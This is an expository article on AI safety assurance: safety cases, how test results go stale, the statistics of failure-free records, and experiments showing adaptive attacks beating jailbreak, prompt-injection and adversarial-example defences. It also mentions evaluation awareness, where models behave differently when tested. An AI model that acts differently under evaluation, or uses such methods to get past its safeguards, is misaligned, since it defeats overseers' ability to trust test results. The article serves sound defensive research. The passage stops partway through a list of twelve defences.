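# Reliance on past evaluations and fixed defences in AI safety assurance

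## What a safety assurance claims and what it rests on

Safety assurance is the practice of showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term also refers to the resulting claim and the evidence that justifies it. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have produced safety assurances for decades, and companies that build AI systems have begun to do so too. When an AI company calls a system safe, it usually relies on tests it has already run, safeguards it has already built, or a similar system it sold earlier that did no harm. Such support can justify the claim when it is written but no longer justify it a year later, even if it is still accurate.

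The most formal kind of assurance is the safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain's nuclear industry introduced it in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace its spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Until then, assurance had mostly meant following design rules, and critics came to think that a builder could follow them without properly asking whether the result was safe.

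### Claim, setting, evidence and argument

Suppose a pharmacy chain put a chatbot on its website last year to answer questions about medicines. The chain rents the chatbot's language model from a supplier and added a filter, a smaller program that reads each incoming message and each draft reply and blocks the dangerous ones. Before the launch, testers made 1,000 requests for harmful help, and the chatbot complied with four. The managers decided it was safe to launch.

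They claim that fewer than one in a hundred harmful requests will get a harmful answer. The setting is the chain's website, where ordinary customers write in English to this model with this filter. The evidence is the test record. The argument from that record to the claim needs at least three premises: that the test requests resemble what customers will send, that the chatbot in service is the one the testers tried, and that it responds to customers as it responded to testers.

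People tend to quote the evidence, which is the only part of an assurance that cannot become outdated. Four failures in 1,000 will always be a correct account of last year's test. The premises can become outdated, but few people notice because the premises are rarely written down.

Published definitions divide an assurance into much the same parts. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for a precise claim, evidence, and an argument linking the two. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), has the same structure. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* adds the setting, requiring a case that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

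Buhl and colleagues call the setting the scope and want developers to specify it: which version of the system the case covers, who has access, how long the case is valid, which changes it allows, and which assumptions it rests on, for example that a certain safeguard resists attack. In their sketch of a case for an advanced AI system, the objective is to keep the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the software around the model and a limited amount of further training. The developer has to write a new case if changes go beyond these limits.

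*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that under *UL 4600*, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, the people who write the safety case decide what "safe" means. Two assurances that a product is safe can therefore mean quite different things.

Few AI assurances are this explicit. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for the most advanced systems. This is partly because safety cases for aircraft and reactors depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. The risks of an AI system, however, change with fine-tuning (further training on new material), scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and memory) and where the system is used, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

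### Past tests, fixed defences and precedent

Safety assurances most often rest on the results of past evaluations, which test what a system can do or what it tends to do. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases for AI to rely mainly on tests of what a system can do. The developer would argue that the model cannot give serious help with, say, a weapon, so it matters little whether it would. That argument weakens as models improve. Once a model is capable of causing the harm, the developer has to argue that something prevents it.

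A safety assurance often rests on a fixed defence, meaning a safeguard that stays the same while those trying to defeat it can learn and change. Trained refusals are one example. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model on those ratings until it declines harmful requests. The ratings vary and contain mistakes, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* notes, so the refusals are uneven too. Filters on inputs and outputs work from outside the model. Isolation protects against the model itself. Engineers test the model on machines cut off from the internet and from the company's other computers, so that nothing it attempts has effects elsewhere. Developers increasingly combine safeguards to limit the damage when one fails, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

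"Fixed" is a matter of degree. If a company updates its filter every month, the filter is fixed for a month at a time, but the test result the company cites comes from testing one particular version.

The third support is the argument from precedent, which holds that a new system or use is safe because a similar earlier one was. European railway rules accept comparison with an existing system as a way to show that a risk is tolerable, and Buhl and colleagues apply the idea to AI. The European Union has made it a rule in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on the most advanced models. Under the Code, a company may do without outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify,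 the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of capability, apart from minor differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to do harm and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk.

The reference model will usually have gone through a full assessment, but a model that was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can qualify without one if the company knows enough about how it works and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The assurance then rests on little more than the absence of known problems, which is fairly weak statistical evidence of safety.

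### Four ways an assurance lapses

A safety assurance is no longer valid once a condition it rests on stops being true, even if nobody notices. This can happen to the assurance for the pharmacy's chatbot in four ways.

The system can change. In spring the supplier replaces the model with a better one that can open documents and photographs, but the filter still reads only typed text. Although the pharmacy has changed nothing, the chatbot on its website is no longer the one the testers tried, and the old figure of four in 1,000 applies only to the previous version.

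The conditions of use can change even if the system doesn't. For example, the chain opens shops in Portugal, and customers start to write in Portuguese. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it receives in use. A younger clientele, or a flu epidemic that changes what people ask about, would also cause it. A test result then loses external validity, the term the glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) uses for how well a result represents behaviour outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the broader concern that safeguards become hard to vouch for once a model interacts with other models, tools and networks that its testers did not have.

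An opponent can adapt, for example by discovering that the chatbot will answer a forbidden question wrapped in a certain kind of story and posting the trick on a forum. This is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. A jailbreak is universal if it works across most harmful requests in a domain. Because opponents adapt, the industry consortium MLCommons separates safety evaluations from jailbreak evaluations. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a safety evaluation tests a system with plainly worded harmful requests, and a jailbreak evaluation disguises the same requests and records how much worse the system does. The pharmacy tested only plain requests, so its score was not evidence about disguised ones, though the managers probably took it as such.

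A second form of attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or document to make a model that reads it act against its user's intent. Once the pharmacy's chatbot can open documents, a leaflet that a customer found online and uploaded in good faith could steer it towards recommending a fraudulent seller. The *International AI Safety Report* found that such attacks succeeded less often as 2025 went on, but Help Net Security still put the success rate at about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would need only about a 7% chance of success to produce that figure, since 0.93¹⁰ is roughly one half. So a defence that stops 93 attacks in 100 can look strong in a table of results and still fail about half the time against someone who tries ten times. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the defence could do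 worse than this calculation suggests.

To find these holes first, developers use red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Much of it is now automated. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) cites RedAgent, a program that writes its own jailbreaks and found 60 severe vulnerabilities in applications built on GPT models. Red-teaming is better evidence than a list of plain questions, but it can also become outdated, because it covers only the attacks that the team thought of in the time it had.

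An attacker's adaptation is arguably just another change in the conditions of use, but it deserves separate treatment because it is deliberate. Some Portuguese customers' messages will fall into a gap in the filter by chance, whereas an attacker searches for a gap and then uses nothing else. A weakness that affects one message in 10,000 in ordinary use may therefore affect nearly every message the attacker sends.

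Finally, a test can stop measuring what it used to measure. The pharmacy reruns the same 1,000 requests every quarter, but the list has circulated and the supplier has trained the latest model on it. The chatbot now refuses all 1,000. This result is weaker evidence of safety than the earlier ones, because it reflects familiarity with the list more than general caution. The same problem arises, less visibly, when a model can tell that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. Fattahi (2026), a briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that shares its title, lists among the report's critical findings that models are learning to distinguish tests from real use.

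Suppose the managers grow uneasy and repeat last year's test. A change to the model might well show up, but the other three would not, because the requests are all in English, none of them uses the trick from the forum, and the supplier's model has already been exposed to all of them. The system could therefore do well on the old test even if the assurance had failed in any of those three ways.

The EU's Code has a similar list. Companies that follow the Code must revise their safety report when they have reason to think that its justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include changes in the model's abilities or tools, changes in its use, serious incidents or near misses, and developments that damage the external validity of the tests. Opponents who adapt are not listed separately, so a new jailbreak would have to count as a near miss or as some other reason to think the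 assessment inaccurate. A separate passage on testing safeguards partly fills this gap by directing companies to consider how likely a safeguard's effectiveness is to change.

### A lapse is not an accident

An assurance can lapse without any harm occurring. The pharmacy's assurance against determined misuse, if it had one, lapses when the forum post appears, even if the first harmful answer comes a year later or never. The new model might be safer than the old one, but the pharmacy has lost its reason for believing that it is safe.

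Harmful answers can also occur when a safety claim is true. If 2,000 harmful requests arrive in a month, a failure rate just under one in a hundred allows almost 20 harmful answers. One bad answer reported in the newspapers is a harm, possibly a grave one, but it does not refute the claim, though it may show that the claim was too weak.

Engineers of self-driving cars have built this separation into their methods. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a tree of claims, with the safety of the whole vehicle at the top and narrower claims below it. A narrow claim can be false without causing any loss, because other mechanisms and safety margins absorb the fault. The standard *UL 4600* therefore has manufacturers attach measurements to claims and set a threshold for each. When a measurement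 crosses its threshold, the claim counts as violated even if nobody has been hurt. The standard also does not let manufacturers rely only on indicators that register events after they happen. Ratiu and colleagues warn that a claim can be false even when every indicator attached to it looks fine.

### Why anyone relies on old evidence

New evaluations take a lot of specialists' time, which is a reason to rely on last year's results even though doing so may seem reckless given all this. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests for most kinds of serious risk and most methods of evaluation, and every company must examine four such risks. A supplier that adjusted its model every two weeks and repeated all the tests each time would not finish one round before the next adjustment.

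Most changes are also small. If the pharmacy corrects the opening hours in its chatbot's standing instructions, the system has technically changed, but repeating 1,000 tests over it would be unreasonable. The Code allows for this by excusing companies from repeating assessments that are "still appropriate" to the risk. The difficulty is that somebody has to judge whether an assessment is still appropriate, often with less information than a new test would give.

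Some evidence of safety also stays valid longer than other evidence. Feakins and colleagues object to AI safety cases that rest on a developer's failure to find problems at the time of release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the case. The pharmacy's chatbot has both kinds of support. Its low failure rate on 1,000 requests depends on the model, the customers and the attack techniques known at the time. It also cannot issue a prescription, whatever anyone types, because it has no connection to the prescription system. That will remain true with a new model or a new jailbreak, unless someone connects the chatbot to that system.

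## What a record without failures can prove

A system can pass a test without a single failure and still fail occasionally in use. The pharmacy's testers saw four failures in 1,000 requests. If they had seen none, the managers would have felt much safer, with some reason. Statisticians can calculate how often a system with such a record might still fail, and that rate is usually higher than the record suggests.

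### The rule of three

If a system gets through n trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, assumes that the system has the same probability p of failing in every trial and that no trial affects another. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05, the conventional cutoff. When n is large, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal statement of the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

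With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. Over a million uses, that record is compatible with about 1,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but anyone who promises fewer failures needs other evidence. The "95%" describes the method. If the system failed once in 1,000 uses, about one in 20 tests of this size would still find no failures.

The same reasoning applies to records with a few failures. Four failures in 1,000 give an upper bound of about 0.9%, which is just low enough to support the pharmacy's claim of fewer than one failure in a hundred.

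Kaur applied the rule to the public lists of requests on which AI developers test their models. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses them all could still comply with up to 0.57% of such requests, or one in 174. If a model's true compliance rate were one in 1,000, it would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 requests, or about 30,000 if the true rate were one in 10,000. The largest of the eight lists that Kaur examined has 2,100 requests.

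In Kaur's analysis, a clean record is still good evidence against common failures, but it is very poor evidence against rare ones, however grave they would be. By the standard used above, a clean run on 299 requests is enough evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, and seven of the eight lists are longer than that. For deciding whether the rate is one in 100 or one in 200, a clean run on AdvBench is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer would be. But if the choice is between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the single harmful answer provides about 26 times as much evidence as the clean run.

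### What counts as one trial

The n in 3/n must be the number of independent trials, but test reports often count something else. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that never broke a certain rule in 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.66%. But they covered only 114 different tasks, and an agent that behaves well on a task once tends to do so again. Counting tasks instead of runs raises the bound to 2.6%.

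Requests written from a common template cause the same problem. Kaur recommends a standard correction, which divides the number of requests, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 requests per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 requests would count as about 150 independent ones. Kaur counts a human tester's hundred attempts as one trial if the tester bases each attempt on the one before.

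For tasks with several steps, the value of a clean record also depends on what happens after a failure. Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided a dangerous task into four stages and tested two of Google's Gemini models on it. They ran each model ten times from the start of each stage, and each model failed all 40 of its runs. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts a model with this record could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. An attempt is one try at one stage, and they wanted 97.5% confidence in the answer.

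The record covers 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps the stages it has already passed. Let p be the chance of success at each stage and B the number of attempts. A model that has to start again needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about Bp⁴ when p is small, whereas a model that keeps its progress needs successes in any four of its attempts, which has a probability of about (Bp)⁴/24 and grows far faster with B. A developer who gives an agent somewhere to save its work could therefore cut the number of attempts an old test record covers by a factor of 18, without making the model better at any stage.

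### An observer with no prior knowledge

The rule of three gives an upper limit for the failure rate, but a manager may want to know how likely the system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) answered this in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them with new evidence.

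Their observer starts with a prior, a spread of belief over all the failure rates λ (in failures per hour) that the software might have. The software then runs for t₀ hours without failing. Software with failure rate λ would last that long with probability e^(−λt₀), so the observer multiplies the belief in each rate by this number and rescales the results to add up to one. High rates lose most of their weight. The result is the posterior, and the observer averages e^(−λt) over it to get the probability that the software will run for another t hours without failing.

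Littlewood and Strigini described the prior by a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The probability of surviving t more hours is then

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they gave every failure rate equal weight, which reduces the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is 1,000/10,000, or 10%. To have an even chance of another billion clean hours, the observer must already have seen a billion.

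Real engineers know more than this observer, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that giving every failure rate equal weight is unrealistic. They therefore asked what an engineer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software had a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. One prior that gives this result has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. An engineer with that prior would have put the chance at 46% before the test began. The test raised it by only four percentage points, so almost all of the final confidence came from the prior.

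Such figures matter in aviation, where critical equipment must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to check a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would appear after 1.1 million years of running one copy, or 114 years of running 10,000 copies.

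They also examined whether engineers could reach the required reliability by testing, repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. For six experimental programs, the wait for the last fault that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The waits are this long because the worst faults show up early, leaving the ones that are slow to appear.

But testing need not take as long as use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. They thought this of little help for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, but computing has since become much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier argument and accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible.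 In their view, the main doubts then concern other matters, such as whether the program that marks each answer as right or wrong is reliable. If a developer puts a million requests to a chatbot and the marking program overlooks a whole class of harmful answers, another million requests will not reveal them. Littlewood and Strigini also wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do, and complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000.

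### Safe predecessors

Companies also argue from precedent, citing the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product of a development method as one trial. If all n products have been safe, and an observer initially considered every success rate equally likely, the probability that the next one will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe products, that probability is 6/7, which leaves a 1 in 7 chance that the next one is unsafe. Reducing the risk to 1 in 100 would take 98 safe products.

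Littlewood and Strigini accept that an observer who was strongly confident before seeing five safe products will be strongly confident about the sixth. But the five products then add little to that confidence, and the observer has to justify the prior in some other way. Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have made many strong claims for their methods, usually with little evidence.

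The formula may even overstate the confidence that earlier products justify, because it assumes that the next product is like them. It accounts for the small number of predecessors, but not for the possibility that the new product differs in some way that matters, as in accidents caused by reused designs. To correct for this, engineers would need a measure of similarity between products, and Littlewood and Strigini found none for software. For example, they had no principled way to decide whether an automatic landing system is similar to a computer that moves an aircraft's control surfaces. The EU's Code of Practice has the same gap, since somebody still has to judge which differences between a new model and its reference model are material.

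A more careful version of the argument relies on small steps. Engineers replace one weak part of a trusted product, test the new part, and build up a record of the product in service before replacing another. Littlewood and Strigini think this is good practice, but they doubt that it can prove very high reliability. Strengthening one part of a mechanical structure can shift strain to a part that was not built to bear it. In some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to lower reliability as to raise it. The argument works best when the parts of a product affect one another in a few well-understood ways. Language models do not seem to meet this condition, since further training can alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer did not mean to change.

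### Working from the worst defensible belief

These results mean that a feasible test adds little confidence, so most of an assessor's confidence has to come from the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this by asking the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as 75% confidence that the software fails at most once in 100,000 uses. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, credit Bishop and colleagues (2011) with the idea. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test, and the assessor reports that level of confidence.

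When an assessor wants to know whether software will keep working, the worst prior concentrates belief on failure rates low enough for the software to have a fair chance of passing the test but high enough for it to fail later. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much more testing this caution requires. Their assessor wants to be 99% sure that a safety system will work the next 46 times it is needed. If the assessor starts with equal belief in every failure probability, 4,602 trials without a failure are enough. They then kept only how much belief that prior places below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those three amounts, the assessor needs 46,861 trials without a failure, about ten times as many.

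The method can also put a value on the belief that a new system is "no worse" than an old one. Salako and Zhao report that Littlewood and colleagues (2020) did this for a system that replaces an older one and for one that moves to a new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of the second case, in which a self-driving car has driven in a city for a winter without a failure and its owners want to know how far that record supports its safety in summer. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that it performs no worse in summer than in winter. The aim is to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

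With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter driving, the assessor's confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Further winter driving adds hardly anything, because the assessor's stated beliefs limit how much winter driving can raise it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios increase confidence as much as about 120 summer ones would.

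This improves on the two usual policies of counting all the old evidence or none of it. But the result is only as reliable as the 90% figure. For the car, the assessor could support that figure with measured conditions, since 14% of winter scenarios were adverse, compared with 9% of summer ones. A similar comparison between two versions of a language model is harder to think of. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car the same throughout and leave software updates to future work.

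Assessors can also gain confidence in a system gradually as it is used. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a company deploys its vehicles in stages. Operation without failures at each stage supports a stronger claim about the next, and the company limits the risk while it has little evidence.

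But a longer clean record does not always increase confidence. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor with the 75% confidence mentioned above who also suspects that the results of successive tests are related. As clean trials accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the software fails at most once in 10,000 uses first rises and then falls. It falls because a very long run of successes makes it more plausible that all the tests were easy, or that the marking program was missing failures. Confidence would not fall if the assessor had good reason to think that the software might contain no faults. That belief can be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system, but Salako and Zhao do not think it reasonable for self-driving cars, because these cars depend on imperfect machine learning.

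### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

The gap between testing and use is unusually wide for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at the AI company Anthropic, point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 queries, a test with 1,000 queries would miss it 99 times out of 100, but a service with a billion queries a day would produce it 10,000 times daily.

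Jones and colleagues try to close the gap by getting more information from each test query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request hundreds of times and then comply. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by asking the same question many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. Even in a test that produced no harmful answers, some queries will have had a higher elicitation probability than others.

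The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should form a nearly straight line when plotted against the score at the top of the range. They fit that line, extend it to estimate the highest score in, for example, 100,000 queries, and convert that score back into a probability.

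To check the method, the researchers used samples of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous query among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests across different sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers. The researchers also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce harm, because many small probabilities add up.

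A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer whose test found no failures would otherwise have only the rule of three. The larger weakness is that the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they could not check it. They also assumed that later queries would be the same kind as the test queries, which leaves out attackers who choose their inputs in response to the model.

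Later methods need fewer samples to measure how often a model gives rare answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how researchers can alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then correct for how much less likely the original is to give the same answers. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. The estimate applies to one query at a time, so a developer still has to know which queries users will send. OpenAI addresses this by estimating how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those it receives in use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this approach also becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

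### Tests that developers use again

A clean result means less if the developer has used the same test to build the system. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers try 100 versions of their filter, each with a true failure rate of four harmful requests in 1,000. They run every version on the same 1,000 test requests and keep the best. A single version has a 1.8% chance of a clean run. If the versions fail on different requests at random, the chance that at least one of the 100 has a clean run is about 84%. Even with honest engineers and sound individual tests, applying the rule of three to that version would then give a reported failure rate of at most 0.3%, when the true rate is 0.4%.

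*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studied this problem in general form. Analysts often set some data aside, called a holdout, to check conclusions drawn from the rest, the working data. If they check, adjust and check again, their conclusions begin to fit chance patterns in the holdout. The paper proposed a reusable holdout, which analysts can consult only through a program that compares the result on the working data with the result on the holdout. If the two agree, the program reports the working result and reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, it reports the holdout result with random noise added.

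Each disagreement reveals a little information, so the protection eventually runs out. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives a limit on the number of bad hypotheses that is proportional to the square of the holdout's size. A test with twice as many requests could therefore handle about four times as many bad hypotheses.

Experience with image recognition suggests that reusing a test can do little damage. For years, researchers compared their programs on the same test photographs from a collection called ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) gathered new photographs by the original procedure and ran the existing programs on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But programs that did better on the old photographs led by even more on the new ones, which would be strange if they had merely adapted to the old test. Recht and colleagues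 concluded that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder, and that reuse had done little harm.

Assuming the same of safety tests would be risky. An ImageNet program makes thousands of mistakes on its test photographs, so lucky selection can't hide most of them. The pharmacy's filter makes only four, few enough for lucky selection to hide. ImageNet researchers also kept the test photographs out of training, whereas the requests in a public safety test can easily end up in a model's training data.

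### The assumptions behind the figures

All of these calculations treat the trials as informative about later use. The plain formulas require the system and the mix of inputs to be the same in both. Where conditions differ, as between winter and summer, someone has to supply a belief about how they compare. Kaur gives a short proof that without such a link, even a long clean record is no evidence about later use. For example, a system might fail only on one kind of input, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of later use. It would almost certainly pass the test and then fail nearly every time in use.

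Existing tests differ from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar list, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from ordinary users. On one measure of similarity in wording, the test requests scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the users' queries. Comparing the tests with real attacks would be more useful, because a test of resistance to misuse need not resemble ordinary conversation. However, Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

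The simpler formulas also assume that trials are independent, though conservative Bayesian inference can allow for some doubt about that. All of them assume that testers recognise failures and that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which may not be true of a model that can tell when it is being tested. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not test whether success rates measured from prepared starting points carry over to deployment. Further trials without failures from the same starting points would lower the calculated risk but would not show whether those rates carry over.

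## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

The calculations so far treat failures as accidents that occur at some rate. An attacker, however, chooses each input based on how the system responded to the last one. Researchers have been testing defences against such attackers since at least 2017. Many defences that stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list failed most of the time against attackers who tailored their attacks to the defence.

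### Two kinds of success rate

Suppose the pharmacy's testers collect 200 jailbreaks from the internet and two get past the filter, an attack success rate of 1%. This is a static test because the attacks are older than the filter, and the 1% is an average over attacks that other people wrote for other systems. An attacker will use one of the two that work, or look for a better one, and may then succeed every time.

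Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against the defence. A static test measures the average of s(a) over a list of attacks, but a determined opponent cares about the largest s(a) among all the attacks they could find. Nobody can calculate this maximum, because nobody can list every possible attack. Testers can only search for it with an adaptive attack, which they revise to suit how the defence works or responds. The maximum is at least as large as s(a) for any attack they find, so finding a strong attack proves that the defence is weak. If they don't find one, the search may just have been poor.

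Repetition makes even a weak attack useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1% and k = 500, that is about 99%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Some tasks are harder to subvert than others, so an attack that has failed ten times on one task will probably fail again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that fit this pattern. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so assuming independence overstates the risk here.

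The formula understates the risk when attackers learn from their failures. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an attacking program had ten attempts per round to extract secrets from a chatbot's hidden instructions. One defence stated the security rules at both the start and end of those instructions. In a test of 25 rounds, it leaked in 0.4% of attempts, and the worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a longer run, it failed in round 277 with a leak that scored 0.95. Scores for the other defences that broke also stayed near zero for a long period and then jumped suddenly, so extrapolating from the early rounds would have missed the jump.

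### Earlier experience with image recognition

Researchers first learned from image-recognition programs that defences can fail when attackers adapt to them. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the program misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting such images, which other researchers had proposed in seven papers over the previous year. They broke all ten by searching separately for images that would evade each one.

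A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified a common reason for such failures. Most attacks rely on gradients, which indicate how the program's output would change if each pixel changed a little. Of the nine defences they examined, all from one leading conference, seven worked by making the gradients useless. Standard attacks then failed, but the pictures that fooled the program still existed, and an attacker could find them by other means.

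Researchers responded by testing new defences against adaptive attacks more often. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any new defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then got past all 13 of the recent defences they examined, although almost all of these had passed such tests. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and required no new techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke someone else's defence without rethinking it for their own.

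Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences. A reader therefore learns little from a safety assurance that says only "tested against adaptive attacks", and also needs to know whether the testers designed the attack for the specific defence and how hard they tried.

### Twelve defences for language models

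*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) argues that work on language models had largely abandoned testing against attackers who adapt to the defence. Developers of defences were instead reusing fixed lists of known jailbreaks and injections, or running general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each one.

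Three of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know.

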